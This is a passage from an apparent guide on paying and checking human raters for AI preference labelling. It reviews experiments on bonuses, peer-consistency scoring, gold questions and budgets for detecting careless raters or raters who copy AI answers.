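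The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. In an experiment with 451 workers and the target fixed at 75%, a bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect, while bonuses of 50 cents and $1 improved the work. On average, workers found 1.4 more typos for each additional dollar of bonus, but the gains shrank as the bonus grew.

A 5-cent bonus is 10% of the base pay, the same proportion as in the fourteen-scheme experiment, but the amount of working time it pays for explains the weak result better. Ho and colleagues set the base pay so that a worker making a reasonable effort would earn about $6 an hour. At that rate, 5 cents pays for 30 seconds of work, and a dollar pays for ten minutes. Workers who spent an extra minute on the article found 0.42 more typos on average, so an extra 30 seconds corresponds to finding about a fifth of a typo more.

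In the earlier example of a preference project, judging 400 pairs carefully takes $400 worth of a rater's time each week. If base pay is $800, a 10% bonus is $80, far too little to make careful work worthwhile unless the rater also fears losing the job or cares about doing it well.

### Tasks where effort doesn't help

Ho and colleagues ran bonus experiments on four tasks in all, and the bonus clearly helped on only two of them:

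| Task | Workers | What earned the $1 bonus | Did more time go with better work? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | 75% of the typos others found | Yes, 0.42 more typos a minute | 1.3 more typos |
| Saying whether two images are identical, for 20 pairs | 800 invited | 80% of pairs right | Yes, 0.17 more right answers a minute | More right answers than under any other payment (p < 0.005) |
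| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | 90% of words right on one of two images | No | No significant effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | 80%, 85% or 90% of words right in five of ten clips | No | No significant effect |

The image task is closest in form to preference labelling, because workers compare two things and choose between two answers. A worker who guessed on all 20 pairs would have earned the bonus less than 1% of the time. Workers offered the bonus did better than even those guaranteed $1.50, so in this task attaching a condition to the money improved the work more than higher pay did.

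Bonuses did not clearly improve accuracy on either transcription task, for different reasons. Workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the handwritten words right, which left little room for improvement. Accuracy on the accented speech was only 75.4%, but workers seem to have been unable to do better. The group with the 85% target did better than the group without a bonus on 52 of the 97 words and worse on 44, about what chance would produce.

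Ho and colleagues cite two other sources that support the same pattern. Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 papers found that performance pay improved average results in laboratory tasks where trying harder helps, such as memory and clerical work. In an early experiment by Harris, people judged how relevant résumés were, and a bonus increased both their accuracy and the time they spent. That task required judgement, so it is closer to preference labelling than transcription is.

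Ho and colleagues recommend running a pilot at flat pay before offering any bonus. The project plots each worker's time against the quality of their work and tries a bonus only if slower workers do better. The pilot is cheap, but the plot can be misleading. Slower workers may do better only because they are more conscientious, and a skilled rater may be both faster and more accurate. A preference project could instead give the same raters two matched sets of hard gold questions, one in the ordinary queue and the other with a clear request to take as long as they need. If raters score the same on both, a bonus for accuracy probably won't improve their scores either.

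### What workers believe about the bonus

To account for their results, Ho and colleagues add the worker's beliefs to the usual model of effort. A worker chooses the quality q that gives the highest value of

$$U(q)=p\,\Pr(\text{base}\mid q)+b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q)-c(q)$$

where p is the base pay, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of producing that quality. The probabilities are the worker's own estimates. The model explains why guaranteeing the base lowered effort, since workers no longer believed that better work made them more likely to receive it.

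A well-calculated bonus can also be too small if raters misjudge how much careful work improves their chances of passing. In the earlier example with 20 gold questions and a pass mark of 17, a bonus of $402 was just enough, because a careful rater passes 99.7% of the time and a guesser almost never does. Suppose raters have heard that the answer key is unreliable, and believe that careful people pass 80% of the time and guessers 20%. The bonus would then have to be about $667, which is $400 divided by the 0.6 difference in pass rates. Publishing how many raters passed each week and correcting faulty questions quickly could work as well as a larger bonus.

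Rare checks create another difficulty, because people may discount money that they will probably not receive. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, measured this in an experiment with 9,861 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker received $1 for alternately pressing two keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each alternation. The workers were divided at random among 18 treatments, including these:

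| Payment on top of the $1 | Average points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,521 |
| An unexpected 40 cents, whatever the score | 1,602 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| A 1% chance of $1 per 100 points | 1,896 |
| A 50% chance of 2 cents per 100 points | 1,977 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |

The 1% chance of $1 is worth an average of one cent per 100 points, but it produced significantly less effort than a guaranteed cent and about as much as a guaranteed tenth of a cent. If raters respond in the same way, a project that checks 1% of labels and pays a large reward for each right answer will get less care than the average payment suggests. Pay based on a weekly test with 20 gold questions depends much less on chance. DellaVigna and Pope found that delaying payment by two or four weeks reduced effort only slightly,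 so adding up the results of the checks and paying later should do little harm.

Paying workers a cent per 1,000 points added only a cent or two to most workers' pay, yet it raised effort by 24%. The 5-cent bonus for proofreading failed, but the comparison groups in the two experiments were different. DellaVigna and Pope told workers without a piece rate that their score would not affect their payment, which would have removed much of their fear of having work rejected. Pressing keys faster also raises the score immediately and with certainty, whereas a worker who rereads an article may find nothing.

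The result for the tiny piece rate is also evidence against the common worry that small bonuses reduce effort. In an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, students answered fewer IQ questions correctly with a very small bonus than with none, possibly because the money weakened their wish to do well. DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict the results of their own experiment. On average, the experts expected the tiny rate to weaken workers' motivation too, leaving effort about 12% below what DellaVigna and Pope's model predicts for that payment. The workers' effort almost exactly matched the model's prediction, which suggests that for people who already work for pay, a small bonus is more likely to be useless than harmful.

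In the same experiment, comparing workers with other participants or telling them why the task mattered raised effort by 15% to 21% at no cost. Every piece rate, even the smallest, raised effort more. Telling raters how a developer uses their labels is therefore worth doing, though the experiment's task was pressing keys quickly, which is a poor model of reading carefully.

### Changing the bonus during the work

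Yin, Chen and Sun studied what happens when a bonus changes between two tasks. In one experiment, workers clicked alternating buttons, and in another they looked for five differences between two pictures. Each task paid a base of 1 cent, plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for reaching a target. The final analysis of each experiment included 100 workers for each of the ten bonus combinations.

When the bonus stayed the same for both tasks, its size had no detectable effect on quality or effort. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay, so it may already have produced as much effort as money could. The experiment also had no group without a bonus. It therefore shows only that raising an already generous bonus may achieve little, not that bonuses don't work.

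Changing the bonus did affect performance. From the first pair of pictures to the second, workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 0.30 differences more than workers who were offered 4 cents both times. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents did worse than the constant 4-cent group by 0.62 differences out of five. Both groups were offered 4 cents for the second task, so the drop in effort came from remembering the higher offer. Yin and colleagues suggest that workers treat the first payment they see as the fair rate.

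The experiment overstates how strongly a typical worker reacts, because the researchers excluded everyone who later misremembered whether the bonus had changed. This removed 18% of the workers on the clicking task and 21% of those comparing pictures, who were probably the people paying least attention to the money. Both tasks took only minutes, and nobody knows whether the disappointment would last for weeks.

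Even so, a preference project shouldn't launch with a generous bonus it can't afford to keep. In the earlier calculation for a six-week contract, the necessary bonus rises towards the end because raters have less future work to lose, and raising pay is at least safer than cutting it.

In *Bonus or Not?*, Yin and Chen (2015) tried to decide separately for each worker when to offer a bonus. Each worker did nine word puzzles, at 5 cents per puzzle, looking for every appearance of a target word on a board of letters. Some puzzles paid a 5-cent bonus for finding at least nine of the eleven appearances. Using data from 50 workers, Yin and Chen fitted a model in which each worker is in one of two hidden states that affect the chance of good work, and a bonus can move the worker from one state to the other. After each puzzle, the program updated its estimate of the worker's state and calculated whether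 a bonus on the next puzzle was worth the money.

They tested three versions of this program against three simple rules: never offering a bonus, offering it on a random half of the puzzles, and offering it on all of them. Each version and rule was tested with 50 workers and scored by counting a good answer as worth 15 cents and subtracting the bonuses paid. Never offering a bonus scored highest of the simple rules. The best version of the program beat it by 27% (p = 0.03). The gains of the other two versions, 3% and 13%, could easily be due to chance.

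The poor result for constant bonuses depends heavily on the value of a good answer. With a bonus on every puzzle, each good answer earns the requester 15 cents and costs 5 cents in bonus, leaving 10. The requester therefore needs 50% more good answers to break even on the bonus. If a good answer were worth $1, an increase of about 5% would be enough. Because a bonus can improve quality and still cost more than it brings in, people running a preference project need a rough estimate of what a careful label is worth before deciding whether to offer one.

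The program would be hard to use for preference labels, because each answer has to be graded before the next task begins. A project could run it on gold questions alone, but it would learn slowly from only 20 a week. Raters might also object if they found out that colleagues had more chances to earn a bonus.

### Cheating, audits and goodwill

Paying people for results can encourage them to get those results dishonestly. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports a field experiment with more than 80 call-centre workers who made over 6,500 calls to donors. Paying workers based on their performance relative to one another raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues. Raters on a preference project have fewer ways to sabotage one another, but they could pass on bad advice in a shared chat room. This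 is another reason to be careful with pay based on relative performance.

Honest workers may also do only what the payment requires. DellaVigna and Pope offered some workers 40 or 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points. They averaged around 2,150 points, about the same as workers paid 4 cents per 100 points, even though the piece rate paid roughly 85 cents for that score. But scores clustered at exactly 2,000, and effort fell substantially in the last three minutes, when many workers had already reached the target. Describing the 40 cents as money the worker would lose by falling short raised effort slightly more than describing it as a gain, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

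Audits can discourage cheating, but they affect some people more than others. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a 2002 study in which Nagin and co-authors varied how closely 768 employees at a US telemarketing company appeared to be monitored. The employees phoned people to ask for donations. Some cheated more when monitoring seemed weaker, as the bonus condition predicts, but a substantial share didn't change their behaviour. A preference project is likely to employ both kinds of people. It needs enough checking to restrain the first without treating the others as suspects, because monitoring can damage the morale of people who would have worked honestly anyway, as the article notes.

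Gifts seem to do little to build goodwill in online work. In an experiment by Gilchrist and colleagues on oDesk, a marketplace for longer jobs, people hired at $3 an hour worked better after an unexpected raise to $4 than people promised $4 from the start. But Ho and colleagues found no such effect in their image task, which took about nine minutes. DellaVigna and Pope's surprise gift of 40 cents raised effort by 5%, which was just short of statistical significance.

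Pay can also affect who finishes the work, which can distort a comparison between pay schemes. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, the share of people who left after learning their payment differed between treatments (p = 0.034), although too few left to change the results much. Over a six-week contract, a strict bonus could cause many more people to leave, including careful raters who were unlucky in the first week. A manager who looked only at the remaining raters might credit the bonus with an improvement that came from raters leaving.

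### From typos to preference pairs

How far these findings apply to preference labels depends on the pair of responses. When the more fluent response contains a dangerous mistake, the rater's work resembles proofreading, and a bonus should help if the rater can find the mistake by reading closely or looking something up. When one response is obviously better, the pair resembles the easy handwriting, because nearly everyone gets it right without a bonus. When the pair requires knowledge of pharmacology that the rater doesn't have, it resembles the accented speech.

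None of the experiments included close calls on which careful people disagree. The researchers could pay for accuracy because they had put the typos into the article themselves or knew which images were identical. On matters of taste, a project can pay only for consistency or agreement, and raters may increase either one without reading more carefully. The proofreading result is evidence that money can produce effort, but that effort went into work the researchers could measure.

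The experiments also measured these effects in short jobs. Workers who proofread one article have little time to learn which answers the checker rewards, recognise test items or share a rule with colleagues, whereas raters on a long contract have weeks. A bonus could lose some of its effect as raters learn these things, or gain some as they come to trust that the project pays it.

These experiments took place before workers could use chatbots. In 2013, a worker who wanted a proofreading bonus had to read the article, but today an AI system could find the typos in seconds. A repeat of the experiment might therefore show a larger gain in accuracy that reflects less human care. Time spent would also be a poor measure of care, since the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI on Mechanical Turk took longer than the others.

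*Incentive-Tuning* (2026) argues that the validity of experiments on people who make decisions with AI assistance depends on how participants behave, and therefore on effective incentives. The 2025 gold-question experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues used preference pairs, but it offered every participant the same bonus, so it can't show what effect the bonus had.

A developer or a large vendor could measure that directly by randomly assigning raters to flat pay or a bonus and comparing their accuracy on hard gold questions that don't count towards pay. Suppose raters judge half of the hard pairs carefully under flat pay and three quarters with the bonus, and guess on the rest. If careful raters get 80% of these questions right, the two groups would score 65% and 72.5%. With 20 questions per rater, and a standard deviation of ten percentage points in raters' underlying scores, the experiment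 would need about 60 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

That is more people than many projects employ. Switching the same raters between flat pay and a bonus from week to week would require fewer people, because each rater's work could be compared under both schemes. But the workers in Yin, Chen and Sun's experiment reacted to the change in pay itself, so raters might do worse in the flat-pay weeks than they would if their pay were always flat. Keeping each rater on one scheme throughout avoids this problem, and a vendor could get enough raters by combining several projects.

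## Dividing a checking budget among the methods

Expert checks cost much more than comparisons between raters. If a peer-consistency bonus could replace expert checks, a project should spend most of its quality budget on having several raters label the same items. Two groups of researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether the bonus can replace them.

### Whether peer bonuses save spot checks

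Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two ways of paying raters. In both, the project checks a random share of labels against trusted answers and rewards raters for matching them. For the other labels, one scheme pays a flat amount and the other pays a peer-consistency bonus.

Under flat pay, a rater's earnings don't depend on what other raters do, so the earlier rule applies: the share of labels checked must be at least the cost of care divided by the extra reward that care earns on a checked label. Under Theorem 3, a project that adds a peer bonus must check at least as many labels as under flat pay before careful work becomes the equilibrium that pays raters best. The theorem holds if raters could settle on a shared shortcut that paid them better than careful, honest work when careful work took no effort and the project checked nothing. Nearly every scheme that Gao and colleagues examined,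 including output agreement and the Dasgupta-Ghosh scheme, meets this condition when there is a shortcut that takes no effort and that all raters see alike.

The proof covers the two ways a project can make careful work the better choice for raters. The first is to check so often that a rater gives up the shortcut even while everyone else still uses it. That rater loses the peer bonus for matching the others, so the checks have to make up for that loss as well as the extra effort. The second is to check often enough that raters would earn more if they all worked carefully than if they all used the shortcut. The shortcut earns a larger peer bonus in this case too, so the checks again have to make up the difference.

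Suppose it costs a rater $1 to judge a pair carefully, and careful raters are right on 80% of pairs. Raters who take the shortcut of picking the longer response are right on half. A right answer on a checked pair earns $66.67, and matching a peer on an unchecked pair earns $2.

| Situation in which care should pay | Checks needed with flat pay | Checks needed with the peer bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A rater expects careful peers | 5% | 3.3% |
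| Everyone compares all working carefully with all using the shortcut | 5% | 7.9% |
| A rater expects peers to use the shortcut | 5% | 9.5% |

Subtracting chance agreement, as Dasgupta and Ghosh do, doesn't change these figures, because it lowers the average peer score by half a point in every case. The bonus reduces the number of checks needed by a third if raters already trust one another to be careful, but nearly doubles it if they don't.

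Theorem 3 accounts for the number of checks but not the cost of rewards, which suits a course where the rewards are grades. Gao and colleagues report that the flat scheme worked well over three years in a large class.

### Spot-check equivalence

Xu, Zhang and colleagues measure a peer score by the share of items a project would have to check against the truth to motivate raters equally well. They call this share the spot-check equivalence. A score with an equivalence of 0 motivates raters no better than random pay, and one with an equivalence of 1 motivates them as well as checking every item.

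In a simulation, 50 raters each labelled 50 of 500 items, with five labels per item and four possible answers. The accuracy of careful work came from a real Mechanical Turk dataset, and each rater's pay depended on how many other raters they outscored. When all raters worked at 60% effort, simple agreement did slightly better than checking 60% of items, and correlated agreement did slightly worse than checking 50%. When most raters shirked, every peer score was equivalent to checking only a small share of items, because agreement with people who are guessing is mostly chance.

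A similar calculation for preference pairs needs only a short formula. Suppose all raters are right with probability a, their errors are independent, and each rater's score is their average agreement with k peers. Comparing how strongly the scores respond to effort, relative to their random variation, gives

$$\text{equivalence}=\frac{k(2a-1)^2}{1+k(2a-1)^2}$$

For raters who are right 80% of the time when careful:

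| Commitment rate of all raters | Two labels per pair | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 11% | 21% | 34% |
| 1 | 26% | 42% | 59% |

At a commitment rate of 0.6 and five labels, the figure is 34%, well below the simulation's 60%. This is partly because a guesser matches a peer half the time with two possible answers but only a quarter of the time with four. Even so, 34% would be valuable, since no project can afford to have experts check a third of its labels.

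### Which assumptions fit preference labels

Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to three assumptions made by Gao and colleagues. The first is that pay is added up item by item, whereas Xu and colleagues use tournaments. The second is that the reward for a checked answer is fixed, although a project could check fewer answers and pay more for each one. The third is that raters who make no effort all see the same signal, whereas careless raters in the simulation guess independently.

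On pay, preference projects fall between the two papers. They can raise the reward per check, but only up to a point, because rare prizes motivate people less than their average value suggests. Adding up pay item by item is closer to normal practice than a tournament. On the shared signal, preference labelling is much closer to Gao and colleagues' model, because raters share shortcuts such as length and AI answers. Xu and colleagues concede this for this kind of work, noting that it is much easier to judge whether a response sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

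Their reply is still useful, because real shortcuts take some effort and raters don't all take the same ones, and a project can measure how much shortcuts affect its scores. Xu and colleagues estimate equivalence without trusted answers by replacing some of one rater's labels with random ones, measuring how far that rater's score falls, and repeating this for many raters. A preference project should run the same test with a shortcut in place of the random labels. For example, it can change a tenth of a rater's labels to favor the longer response and recalculate the score, then repeat the test using an AI's choices. If the average score rises, a bonus based on it would pay raters to take that shortcut instead of reading the responses.

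*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* compares peer scores by the smallest budget each needs to sustain a target level of effort, but it assumes that all raters work at that level. Until a project has run the shortcut test on its own data, it should use overlap to look for problems and base bonuses on gold questions.

### A plan for 100 raters

A project with the workload in Liu, Wang and colleagues' example has 100 raters who each produce 1,000 labels a week. A 40-hour week gives them 2.4 minutes to compare each pair of responses, so the responses must be short. At $20 an hour, a label costs 80 cents and the weekly wage bill is $80,000. If experts earn $60 an hour and take six minutes a pair, an expert label costs $6, as much as 7.5 ordinary ones.

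Most pairs should get one label. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much extra labels on the same item helped predict a panel's judgements in three collections of dialogue. The second extra label helped 32% to 38% as much as the first. Spreading a fixed number of labels over more items beat concentrating them on fewer in all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. This should not be treated as a universal rule, according to the paper, which measured prediction rather than rater quality. To compare its raters, a project still needs some pairs labelled by more than one of them, but a small sample is enough.

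| Method | Weekly amount | Share of labels | Cost as share of raters' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy gold questions | 20 per rater | 2% | 2% |
| Hard gold questions | 10 per rater | 1% | 1% |
| Repeat items | 20 per rater | 2% | 2% |
| Overlap | 2,000 pairs with three labels each | 4% | 4% |
| Expert re-labels | 500, drawn at random | 0.5% | 3.75% |
| New gold questions | 100, with three expert labels each | 0.3% | 2.25% |

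The total is 15% of raters' pay, or $12,000 a week. The project gets labels on 91,000 different pairs instead of 100,000 and employs two full-time experts.

The next table shows what these checks can detect, assuming that careful raters get 97% of the easy gold questions and 80% of the hard ones right, match their own earlier choice 95% of the time, and match an expert 73% of the time. For overlap, the assumptions are that errors are independent and peers are right on 80% of pairs.

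| Method | After one week | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy gold questions | Catch 82% of raters at η = 0.5 and 23% at η = 0.8 | Tell η = 0.8 from η = 1 with about 5% error each way |
| Hard gold questions | Workforce's η on hard pairs, to within 0.09 | To within 0.05 |
| Repeat items | Catch 84% of raters at η = 0.5 and 30% at η = 0.8 | Tell η = 0.8 from η = 1 with about 8% error each way |
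| Overlap | Each rater's accuracy, with a standard error of 8 points | Standard error of 4 points |
| Expert re-labels | Workforce's η on all pairs, to within 0.18 | To within 0.09 |

Only gold questions and repeats can identify a careless rater within a week, and only if the rater is very careless. The repeat figures are the least certain. If careful raters repeat their own earlier labels 68% of the time, as in the three-day retest, four weeks of repeats provide almost no information about any one rater. The overlap figures don't hold if raters take the same shortcut.

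Experts re-label only five of each rater's labels a week, which is far too few to judge any one rater, so the re-labels are used to measure the whole batch. If 3% of the batch's labels are ones that no careful rater could have given, 500 re-labels measure that share to within 1.5 percentage points.

Liu, Cai and colleagues warn that a project with too few gold questions is open to attack, citing a 2018 paper by Checco and colleagues on how workers can exploit gold questions. In this plan, each of the week's 100 new gold questions appears in about 30 raters' queues, while an ordinary pair appears in one or three. Raters who compared notes could therefore identify the gold questions, so the project should retire each one after about a week.

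Spending 15% of the budget on checks breaks even if checking and the response to it raise the average commitment rate from 0.80 to 0.86, using the rough rule that the value of labels grows with η². This estimate leaves out the cost of bonuses. It also treats careless labels as random, so it understates the benefit of removing a shortcut that many annotators share.

### When conditions change

| Weekly amount | Standard plan | Few experts | Ten raters | AI copying suspected |
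|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy gold questions per rater | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Hard gold questions per rater | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 that the AI gets wrong |
| Repeat items per rater | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Labels per rater on pairs with three labels | 60 | 60 | 30 | 120 |
| Expert re-labels in total | 500 | 40 | 50 | 500 |
| Expert labels for new gold questions | 300 | 120 | 90 | 300 |
| Cost as share of raters' pay | 15% | 11% | 17.5% | 18% |

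**Few experts.** If the project has 16 expert hours a week instead of 80, it should use most of them on gold questions. In the standard plan, each expert label for a new gold question supports ten checks of raters, while each re-label supports one. But with only 40 new questions a week, 75 of the 100 raters see each one, so answers will leak sooner. The remaining 40 re-labels are too few to estimate the workforce's η and are better used to find unclear guidelines.

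A project can also save expert time by having checked raters help check others. Zarkoob and colleagues describe a 2019 proposal by Goel and Faltings to score a small group of raters on gold questions, then use that group's labels on other items to score everyone else. This method assumes that raters behave the same way on every item. A rater who is careful only on items that look like tests would pass, and the project would then judge other raters by that person's careless labels.

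In a project with ten raters, each rater still needs 30 gold questions a week, but fewer people share the cost of writing them. If all ten answer the same 30 new questions, the expert labels cost 6.75% of raters' pay, compared with 2.25% in the larger project. The hard questions give only 100 answers a week, so the estimate of the workforce's η is accurate to within 0.29 after one week and 0.14 after four.

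With only ten raters, overlap also becomes harder to interpret, because two people who share a habit make up a fifth of the workforce. The plan therefore halves the amount of overlap. A peer-consistency bonus is a particularly bad idea here, since ten people can easily agree on a rule for choosing labels. But an expert can talk through five re-labelled pairs with each rater every week, which would be difficult with 100 raters.

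Ordinary gold questions become less effective when raters can copy answers from an AI that is usually right. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study people who can either submit an AI's answer or work to find its mistakes. They prove that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the payment needed to sustain effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Under any rule that never pays less for more right answers, the necessary payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero. They say this also covers random gold questions and agreement checks.

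Suppose care costs $1 a pair, the project checks 5% of pairs, and a careful rater finds 80% of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 95% of the time, care raises the rater's accuracy by four percentage points, and the bonus for each right answer on a checked pair must be $500. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the bonus must be $2,500. If the AI is wrong on every checked pair, a bonus of $25 is enough, however accurate the AI is on the other pairs.

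Yin, Su and Li propose planting items on which the AI is wrong and paying a bonus only for correct answers on those items. They optimize the share of planted items together with the rest of the labelling budget, because planted items yield no new labels. In one of their solved cases, where base pay is twice the cost of full effort and the bonus is six times that cost, the best share is 24%, far above the 5% that many of the examples here assume. Their experiments simulated how people would respond, so they don't show whether real raters would respond the same way.

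In their main design, the project supplies the AI assistant and can make it err on purpose. A preference rater is more likely to use a private chatbot, so the project has to find pairs that common models get wrong. The 500 pairs that experts re-label each week are a good source. The project can run several models on them, pick out the pairs where a model disagrees with the expert, and ask more experts to confirm which are clear mistakes by the AI. There will be fewer such pairs as models improve.

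With twenty of these questions a week and a pass mark of 13, about 3% of careful raters fail. A rater who copies the AI on every pair gets none right, and one who copies it on half the pairs passes only 2% of the time. A rater who copies a different model that gets half of the questions right passes 13% of the time. The ten easy gold questions are still necessary because otherwise a rater could pass by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer.

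The plan also doubles overlap so that the project can measure how much annotators agree beyond what the AI's answer explains. Zhang and colleagues found that correlated agreement and Dawid-Skene detect cheaters well when few of them copy an AI, but do much worse as the share of copiers grows. Repeated questions also become less useful, because an annotator who copies from a model will often get the same answer both times.

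### Adaptive checking

A project can save checks by concentrating them where problems are more likely. In the earlier case of 90 careful raters and ten with η = 0.5, a 20-question test with a pass mark of 17 fails about eight careless raters and usually no careful ones. Giving another 40 questions only to those who failed takes about 330 questions, compared with 4,000 for everyone. With a pass mark of 36 out of 40, this second test misclassifies about 1% of careful raters and about 1% of careless ones. The two careless raters who passed the first test will probably fail the next week, since a careless rater has a 3% chance of passing twice in a row.

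Whether a label is checked can also depend on what the label is, as in Zarkoob and colleagues' peer-grading model. In one of their numerical examples, applied here to safety flags, 20% of responses are truly harmful, three raters judge each response, and careful raters are right 90% of the time. The reward for matching an expert's check is 25 times the cost of rating carefully.

If the project checks every report at the same rate, an expert has to look at 50% of responses. If the rate can depend on the label, the best rates under the paper's formulas are 29% for "harmful" reports and 10% for "harmless" ones, and the expert looks at only 18% of responses. The reduction shrinks with more raters per response, and with ten the expert has to look at 23%.

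Zarkoob and colleagues prove that using each expert answer to check all three raters increases the expert's total work. Checking all three would give raters who say "harmless" extra chances to be paid, so the project would have to check more often to keep careful work worthwhile. The project should therefore decide separately whether to score each rater, even when it already has the expert's answer.

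The project should keep targeted checks separate from the random sample and use only the random sample to accept or reject a delivery. Suppose 500 random re-labels contain 15 serious errors, and another 200 aimed at suspicious labels contain 40. The estimated error rate is 3% from the random sample alone, but it would be 7.9% if the two were combined.

If disagreement with peers triggers extra checks, raters with minority tastes will unfairly face more of them. A rater who does well on questions with clear answers should therefore return to the ordinary rate of checking.

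### Warning patterns

Each method has blind spots, so a combination of results often says more than any single score.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree with one another but do badly on hard gold questions or expert re-labels | A shared shortcut, or knowledge they all lack | Suspend any agreement bonus. Look for a cue that predicts the shared errors, and add gold questions on which it fails. |
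| A rater does well on easy gold questions and badly on hard ones | Skimming difficult pairs, or lack of knowledge | Give an announced test with extra time. Train or reassign the rater if the score stays low. |
| A rater matches nearly all repeats but does poorly on gold questions | A fixed rule, or notes of earlier answers | Compare the rater's choices with length, formatting and an AI's answers. |
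| A rater does well on gold questions but often changes answers on repeats | Close calls, or no settled opinion | Offer a tie option and leave pay alone. |
| A rater does well on gold questions but often disagrees with peers | A difference of taste, or a different reading of the guidelines | Ask for reasons on a few pairs. Keep the labels if the reasons fit the guidelines. |
| A rater is right where an AI is right and wrong where it is wrong | Copying, or the same mistakes made honestly | Ask the rater to judge new pairs on a call and explain each choice. |
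| Many good raters miss the same gold question | A wrong answer key | Withdraw the question and correct everyone's score. |
| Gold scores rise but agreement with experts doesn't | Raters recognise the gold questions | Replace the pool and change how the questions enter the queue. |
| Agreement with experts falls across the whole workforce in one week | Harder pairs, changed guidelines or a different expert | Have another expert judge the same sample before blaming the raters. |

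In a project that tracks several scores for each of 100 raters, some of these patterns will appear by chance every week. The project should act on a pattern only if it persists in new data. If the evidence points to a faulty question, however, the project can withdraw that question at once.
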